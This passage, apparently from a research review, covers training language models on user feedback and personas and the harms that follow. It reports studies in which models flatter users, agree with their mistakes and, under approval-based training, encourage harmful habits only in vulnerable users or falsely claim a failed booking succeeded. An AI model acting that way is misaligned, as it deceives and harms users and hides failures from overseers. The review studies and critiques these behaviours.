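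A complaint becomes a preference pair in three steps:

1. GPT-4 summarizes what the feedback reveals, for example that the user prefers concise answers.
2. The reply that drew the complaint becomes the rejected reply.
3. GPT-4 writes a new reply to the same conversation, with the summary as an instruction, and this becomes the preferred reply.

The process produced 20,281 pairs. In other versions, the model being trained writes both replies, one with the summary of the user's preferences and one without. Shi and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on the data did better on standard benchmarks and in comparisons guided by these summaries.

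In the main version, a real person rejected the first reply, so the evidence against that reply is stronger than in ALOE. The label's preference for the new reply is still a guess, because the user never saw it. When GPT-4 judged such pairs without the summary, it often favoured the reply written without regard to the preference. With the summary, it preferred the tailored reply over 70% of the time when GPT-4 had written it, but only about half the time when a smaller model had. Shi and colleagues discarded the smaller models' pairs in which GPT-4 did not prefer the tailored reply. Even with the summary, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 57% of comparisons, while the humans agreed with one another on 63%.

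#### Corrections and long histories

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) also use what a person wrote in earlier conversations. Their method, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), first summarizes each user's history as a persona, then makes preference pairs. If the user followed a reply with a correction or clarification, the model uses it to rewrite the reply, and the rewrite is preferred to the original. If there was no follow-up, the model writes 64 replies, and a reward model with access to the persona picks the best and the worst. DPO then trains the model on these pairs, with the conversation and the persona in its input.

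Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on WildChat conversations, and the version with corrections used conversations from 1,268 people. They tested it on the last five conversations of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 read each user's earlier conversations, then compared each new reply with ChatGPT's original one. The table shows how often o3 chose the new reply when the model had the persona in its prompt.

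| Training | Personal fit | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 31.3% |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 54.6% | 47.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the user's feedback | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| General-purpose reward | 54.2% | 48.4% |
| Reward based on the user's persona | 62.3% | 52.5% |

About two thirds of the gain from rewriting also appeared when the model rewrote its replies without the user's feedback. The feedback added a further eight points, which is substantial but much smaller than the full gain over the untrained model.

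Ten people also compared replies from the two RLHI versions with replies from the model without RLHI training, and preferred the RLHI replies in 73% and 74% of cases. They judged randomly chosen turns from other people's conversations, so the result is better evidence that the replies were good in general than that they suited the original user.

The corrections need heavy filtering because some of the feedback was harmful or contradicted the user's earlier request. Without filtering, rewriting raised the overall score by 2.5 points instead of about 23. Jin and colleagues also replaced ChatGPT's replies in the training conversations with new ones from Llama, to avoid training on ChatGPT's text. As a result, a user's complaint about ChatGPT's reply may not apply to the Llama reply that replaced it.

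Not every follow-up is a complaint. Jin and colleagues classified 26.5% of all user messages as renewed attempts with feedback, while Shi and colleagues found dissatisfaction in 4.4% of utterances in the part of WildChat they studied. The first category includes messages that only add a detail, perhaps because the reply helped the user realize what they wanted. Treating that reply as a failure could discourage the model from producing useful first drafts.

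The histories suggest that users' preferences differ from those built into ALOE's judge. Among 5,000 WildChat users, language-model summaries indicated that 84.5% preferred serious, formal replies and 4.9% casual, humorous ones. Half wanted expansive answers and 36% concise ones. People who use ChatGPT for work may want something else from friendly chat, but a model trained to be brief and lively by default would start with a style many of them don't want.

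Diversity helped here too, as training on a few conversations from each of many people gave better results than training on the same amount of data from ten people. Jin and most of his co-authors work at Meta, but the paper describes an experiment on public records and doesn't show how Meta trains its products.

#### Profiles from what people post

Someone who has never used an assistant may still have left evidence of their tastes elsewhere. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026) builds user profiles from two million posts on the social network Bluesky. A language model lists the interests and traits that each post suggests. It then removes duplicates and contradictions and writes a short biography, leaving out precise times and places to protect the person's identity.

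A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, predicts how the person in each biography would respond to a request or recommendation, and a smaller model learns from these predictions through supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues compared this with training on invented profiles. Profiles from posts gave better results in 13 of 15 tests on films, books and news, and higher average scores on open-ended requests for all five models. With Qwen3-8B, the average for open-ended requests was 5.6 out of 10 without training, 6.7 with invented profiles and 7.3 with profiles from posts. For Qwen3-14B, which started at 7.8, profiles from posts raised the average by less than 0.1.

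The gain seems to come from more varied profiles, since the responses are still a model's guesses, which no Bluesky user confirmed. GPT-OSS-120B also scored the open-ended replies, although Li and colleagues found its scores close to human ratings. The method did not improve predictions of PRISM participants' preferences, and Li and colleagues attribute this to forcing the biographies into PRISM's fixed categories. It made music recommendations worse, partly because the profiles contained little about music.

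#### People who leave no trace

Bluesky profiles leave out people who don't post, and WildChat has corrections only from users who complain. *WildFeedback*, RLHI, UserLM-8b and the user simulator fine-tuned by Suh and colleagues all draw on WildChat, so they share its gaps. WildChat is also repetitive, and Naous and colleagues removed about a fifth of its English conversations as near-duplicates.

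Shi and colleagues found neither satisfaction nor dissatisfaction in 87% of the conversations they searched. In Jin and colleagues' analysis, only 1.25% of the messages were praise, while 40% just made a new request. A new request can mean that the reply was fine or that the user gave up.

If 300 of 1,000 replies disappoint their readers and one disappointed reader in five complains, a system that treats silence as approval would count 240 bad replies as good, about a quarter of the replies it considers approved. *WildFeedback* avoids this mistake by using only conversations that contain a feedback signal, but it then learns mainly from users who give feedback. If 100 users want longer answers and 100 want shorter ones, and the first group complains twice as often, two thirds of the preference pairs will favour longer answers. The model would again be following a majority, although this one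 exists only among the complaints.

A service can estimate this bias by asking a random sample of silent users to rate the last reply. If those who respond are much less satisfied than the service had assumed, it should stop counting silence as approval and give more weight to feedback from groups that seldom complain. Some users will ignore this request too, so the service should also compare those who respond with those who don't.

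## When fitting the user harms the user

A model could learn exactly what pleases each person and still serve them badly. Suppose Maureen is proud of watering her tomato plants twice a day, but this is turning their leaves yellow. She would enjoy hearing that she is doing everything right. ALOE's judge might give that reply full marks, because its criteria cover style, relevance to the profile and liveliness, but not truth. PrefDisco checks whether answers are correct, but Li, Bose and colleagues point out that it doesn't test for excessive adaptation or for agreement at the expense of accuracy.

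### Agreeing with the user's mistakes

Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery *sycophancy*. According to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), the literature doesn't clearly separate it from personalization. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by counting agreement as sycophancy only when the model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction or qualification. A model serves Maureen well by accepting that she likes jokes, but not by accepting that her plants need more water.

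Personalization can increase inappropriate agreement because a profile contains a user's beliefs as well as their tastes, and both help predict which reply the user will like. To measure the effect, Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 3,298 messages from invented users and designed each message to invite unwarranted agreement. They gave the messages to 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and varied only the text before each message. A judge model with notes on the validity of each claim graded the replies, and its grades matched human labels about 92% of the time.

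| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +7.0 |
| Another user's profile | Little change |
| A long conversation about science and coding | −1.5 |
| A long conversation with personal content, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| The user's profile, then the science conversation | +2.4 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.5 |

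Adding the user's profile raised the average rate by about a third, from roughly 22% without any added text. Another user's profile made little difference, which suggests that the models were responding to information about the particular user, the kind that personalization training teaches a model to collect. The increase ranged from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and was no smaller for high-stakes claims than for medium-stakes ones. The users were invented and the messages were meant to provoke agreement, so these figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

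Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real conversation histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 American students took their everyday questions to a study chatbot, sending an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The table shows how often a reply didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong, and how much that rate rose when the model also had a student's conversations or a memory profile distilled from them.

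| | No history | Increase with conversations | Increase with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 12 points | 45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 2 points | 33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | 4 points | 16 points |

The memory profile came with an instruction to personalize, and that instruction may have caused more of the increase than the profile did. The estimates are also less precise than they look. If the published regression is taken literally, each estimate applies to the only eight participants who were neither men nor liberals, although the other groups didn't differ significantly.

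The participants also rated how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. Giving the model access to a participant's conversations improved the match only when the model could infer that person's politics. In those cases, ratings rose by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 on a four-point scale. A model that gets better at learning about its user may therefore also echo the user's views more closely.

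#### What a memory system leaves out

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems, which reduce past conversations to short notes. A simulated user expressed a misconception in a short chat. The researchers then asked a model a related question, giving it either the whole chat or a commercial memory system's notes on it. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any history switched to the user's wrong answer.

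On moral questions with a widely accepted answer, GPT-5.2 switched its answer 5.7% of the time when given the whole chat and 41.2% of the time when given notes from Mem0, one of the three memory systems. On science and medicine questions, the figures were 1.1% and 3.5%. A model may treat a moral rule in its notes as a request to judge by that rule, which could explain part of the difference.

The notes often preserved the user's claim without the assistant's objection. With Mem0, the average switching rate on moral questions was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the misconception and 42.1% when it had argued against it. When the user accepted the correction, the rate fell to 6.9%. Bensal and colleagues at the AI company Writer report that including the assistant's turns or summarizing the whole conversation reduced the problem without making the system worse at recalling facts.

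Personalization can still cause factual errors, despite the small effect on science questions. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes errors that arise when information about a user shifts the answer towards what that user would like to hear.

#### How training encourages agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters only weakly prefer replies that agree with them, though this preference is a common explanation for sycophancy. In three datasets of human choices, people chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where the user was right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three families of open models. It concluded that most sycophancy arises in pre-training and SFT, and that preference training plays a secondary role.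 If so, removing flattering pairs from ALOE's DPO stage wouldn't be enough to prevent sycophancy, because SFT on the tailored replies comes first.

A judge model's instructions can also encourage agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to favour agreement, such as supportiveness, and had Claude Opus write two sets of grading instructions for each, one promoting the value and one promoting its opposite. The instructions for social harmony were to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on the judge's scores. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the instructions promoted the values and 36.9% when they promoted the opposites. The difference was small, but promoting the value led to more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values. With 20 randomly chosen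 values, the direction of the difference varied.

#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

This problem occurred in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. An update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, made the chatbot flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company had also seen ChatGPT's memory of users make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

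OpenAI's usual tests missed the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It has since promised to add one and to treat sycophancy as a reason to block a launch. The account includes no measurements, so we can't tell how much the new reward contributed, but it shows that users' approval can rise while a model gets worse for them.

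#### Testing and remedies

A developer can test for sycophancy by asking the same question with the user's profile, with another user's profile and with no profile, then checking whether the facts in the answer change. *OP-Bench* (2026) also tests whether a model endorses exaggerated value claims or confirms a memory it doesn't have.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the profile when a task calls for correction. This is hard to apply when a good answer requires both correction and the profile. Maureen's question about watering is factual, but her bad knee is relevant to the advice. As a compromise, the model could settle the facts without the profile, use the profile to adapt the advice and wording, and then check that no claim has changed. This takes extra computation, and the final check has to catch omissions as well as errors.

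### Exploiting the users who are easiest to please

Suppose 98 of 100 users approve of honest advice about a harmful habit, while the other two approve only if the model encourages the habit. A model that treats everyone the same gets 98 approvals for honest advice or two for encouragement. A model that can tell the groups apart gets all 100 by encouraging only the two vulnerable users. Encouraging the habit therefore increases total approval only when the model can adapt to each user.

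In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small and now long outdated model, on approval from simulated users. When every user in a therapy-like chat rewarded encouragement, the model learned to support drug use, theft and violence. In a travel-booking task where the tool always failed, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because the user couldn't see the error.

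In another version of the therapy chat, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users while advising the others appropriately. The descriptions of the 2% hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result didn't rely on that particular hint.

The usual tests would probably miss this. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the model's scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity were no different after training than before. A random sample of 100 conversations would have a 13% chance of including no vulnerable users.

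The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the therapy chats, even when it made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

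Williams and colleagues designed the feedback to be exploitable and didn't test real users, so their experiment shows what training on approval can produce but not how often it happens. Later evidence from deployed systems is milder. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), developers rewarded a model for replies likely to attract "Love Reactions" from users. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because the model had picked up phrases like "bye, sending love!" that had attracted such reactions before. Giving this reward less weight kept the figure to 2.0% and prevented the most repetitive replies. The "bye" replies and the GPT-4o update both show models learning to win approval without serving users better, but neither shows a model singling out vulnerable people.

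Developers can limit the weight of approval in the reward and report harmful replies separately for users who seem isolated or dependent. They can also send the model the same message with only the user's traits changed, as Williams and colleagues did in some of their examples. But even a small weight on approval still rewards manipulation, and developers can test only the vulnerabilities they think of. Asking users a week later whether the advice helped would catch some harm that an immediate rating misses, though many wouldn't reply.

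### Guessing tastes from identity

Before Maureen states any preference, a model may have her age, her former job and her dialect. It might then simplify an explanation because she is a retired bus driver, although she enjoys thorough ones. This repeats the averaging problem within a smaller group, and she may never find out that other people get a fuller answer.

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, tested what several popular chatbots recommended to users from four American racial groups. The recommendations followed racial stereotypes whether users stated their identity or revealed it only through indirect cues. The replies also obscured the influence of identity on the recommendations.

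The standard way to detect such effects is to keep the request the same and vary only the user's identity. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) uses eight versions of each prompt, combining two ages, two genders and two national backgrounds. But the result can depend on how the prompt conveys the identity. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compares six kinds of cue, including names and explicit statements, across seven models. The cues had broadly similar effects but differed enough to change some conclusions about bias. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) similarly compares first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels. A model that passes a test with explicit labels may therefore still treat people differently because of their dialect, which can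 show in every message they write.

Some differences between replies are justified, since someone new to a country may need different tax advice. One way to tell these from faults is to state the same preference clearly in each version of the prompt. If Maureen and a young engineer both ask for a thorough explanation and only the engineer gets one, the model can't have been filling in missing information about what Maureen wanted.

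ALOE's personas have an unexpected advantage here because Wu and colleagues paired profiles and personalities at random. A bus driver in their data is as likely as anyone else to enjoy long explanations. Training on these personas therefore gives a model little basis for inferring preferences from occupation, unless GPT-4o's stereotypes affected the replies it wrote.

Asking the user is the most direct remedy, and the answer should replace the guess. Removing identity from the profile helps less, because dialect and topics still reveal it. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that chatbots should disclose when identity has influenced a recommendation. The replies in their study obscured that influence, so an operator couldn't rely on the model's own explanation and would have to compare replies with and without the identity cue.

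### Learning more than the user meant to reveal

A model trained to ask questions collects personal facts by design. RLPA's reward, for example, encourages the model to guess a user's marital status even when the conversation has nothing to do with marriage. A friendly model may collect even more. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites research in which humanlike and persuasive chatbots made people likely to disclose more than they intended. Some users try to edit out sensitive details, but this is tedious and they miss some.

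A model can also infer personal information that the user never stated. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) tested how many of 21 personal attributes, including demographic and clinical ones, a model could infer from a single conversation. In the most extreme case, it correctly inferred 15 from an ordinary exchange with no attempt to trick the user. According to *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), earlier research found that such leaks can add up over repeated conversations.

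Two recent tests measure leaks of personal information at different points. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), a judge model reads each of the user's messages and marks which of 24 attributes a careful reader could narrow down, whether the user stated or only implied them. *InferPriv* (2026) covers messages that leave the conversation. An adversarial model sees only the outgoing message and gets three guesses at a private fact about the writer. If Maureen's assistant emails the allotment committee to ask for a tap, the test would show whether the email reveals a medical condition she never meant to share.

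Using a fact in the wrong context can also harm the user, even if they disclosed it willingly. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) gives the example of a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's past interest in cosmetic surgery. A judge that rewards every reference to the profile would score this as good personalization.

Choosing questions by the value of their information partly protects privacy, because it rules out asking a user about her marriage when she wants help with tomatoes. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes letting systems freely use low-stakes preferences, such as tone and length, while requiring stronger consent and deletion rights for information about health, religion, politics and emotional states. But deleting "heart condition" from a profile achieves little if the operator keeps the conversation from which a model inferred it. Even if the operator removes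 names from the conversation, a model can still infer the condition from the rest of the text.

### Who should set the limits

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues note in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (2024) that a few developers and researchers set the norms for hundreds of millions of users, which can exclude whole groups. Personalization could help, but they argue that it needs bounds. Their earlier preprint, *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), proposes three tiers, in which users adapt a model to themselves within limits set by organizations and by national or international rules.

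Gârbacea puts more emphasis on the harm of not adapting. The people who rate replies are mostly English-speaking, Western and educated, so a model without personalization imposes their taste on everyone else. Gârbacea calls this a form of manipulation too, and considers its harms certain and the risks of personalization manageable. Averaging preferences may also narrow people's opinions. A study Gârbacea cites found that extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more neutral essays on contested questions.

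Both sides want firm bounds, and they differ mainly over which risk deserves more weight. Calling both kinds of influence manipulation hides an important difference, since a model that treats everyone alike can't single out the two users in 100 who reward bad advice. Gârbacea's side can reply that someone has to set the bounds, and if a few developers do it, their rules will bring back the exclusion that Kirk and colleagues describe. Both sides can cite the GPT-4o episode. It showed how a reward based on approval can go wrong, but OpenAI also conceded in its first post about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users.

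Gârbacea proposes dividing model behaviour into three categories. Style, tone, length and level of expertise may adapt to the user. Value-laden or emotionally charged topics require safeguards, such as transparency and user control. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm must stay the same for everyone. Gârbacea's reason is that behaviour in the first category mainly affects the user, while behaviour in the third affects others. But false reassurance about an illness may harm only the person who asked for it. A better reason for keeping facts the same for everyone is that people can't meaningfully agree to a falsehood, because they don't know which decisions they will base on it.

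#### Reassurance and medical advice

Suppose Maureen writes that her chest tightens when she carries the watering cans. She is sure it's just her age and wants reassurance. Her profile shows that she hates fuss and enjoys a joke. Chest tightness during effort can be a sign of heart disease, so she needs to see a doctor promptly.

At first, the model seems able to adapt its style to the user without changing the facts. It can be warm and brief, and can joke that the tomatoes will survive a day without her, as long as it clearly tells her to call the doctor today. A worried user who likes detail could get the same advice with a longer explanation.

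A reply's style can mislead even when every statement in it is true. The model could truthfully tell Maureen that most chest pain isn't a heart attack and that many people tire more easily at 67. But if it puts the advice to see a doctor last, or leaves it out to keep the reply short, she may do nothing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count leaving out a relevant concern as a possible form of sycophancy. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) similarly warns that robots in therapy and rehabilitation may keep to exercises that patients find comfortable and avoid harder ones that they need. PrefDisco found that following even ordinary preferences about how to explain an answer can make it less accurate.

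Goals are harder to classify than style. Maureen mentioned only that she wants to feel calm, but she presumably also wants to stay well, and the model shouldn't put her calm ahead of her health. In other cases, a wish not to know deserves respect. Someone with an incurable illness may ask for help planning a family holiday and not want to hear survival statistics. The model can leave the figures out if no decision depends on them, but it should offer them if the person later asks whether to begin a demanding treatment.

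A rule about decisions therefore works better than a line between style and facts. A model may adapt what an answer includes and how it is worded, as long as the user can still make any decision that depends on it. Developers could test this by writing replies to the same symptom for users with different profiles, then asking readers what each reply advises the user to do and how soon. The readers' answers should match across profiles. This test works only when doctors agree on what the user should do. When they disagree, the model should explain the disagreement, even to a user hoping for simple reassurance.
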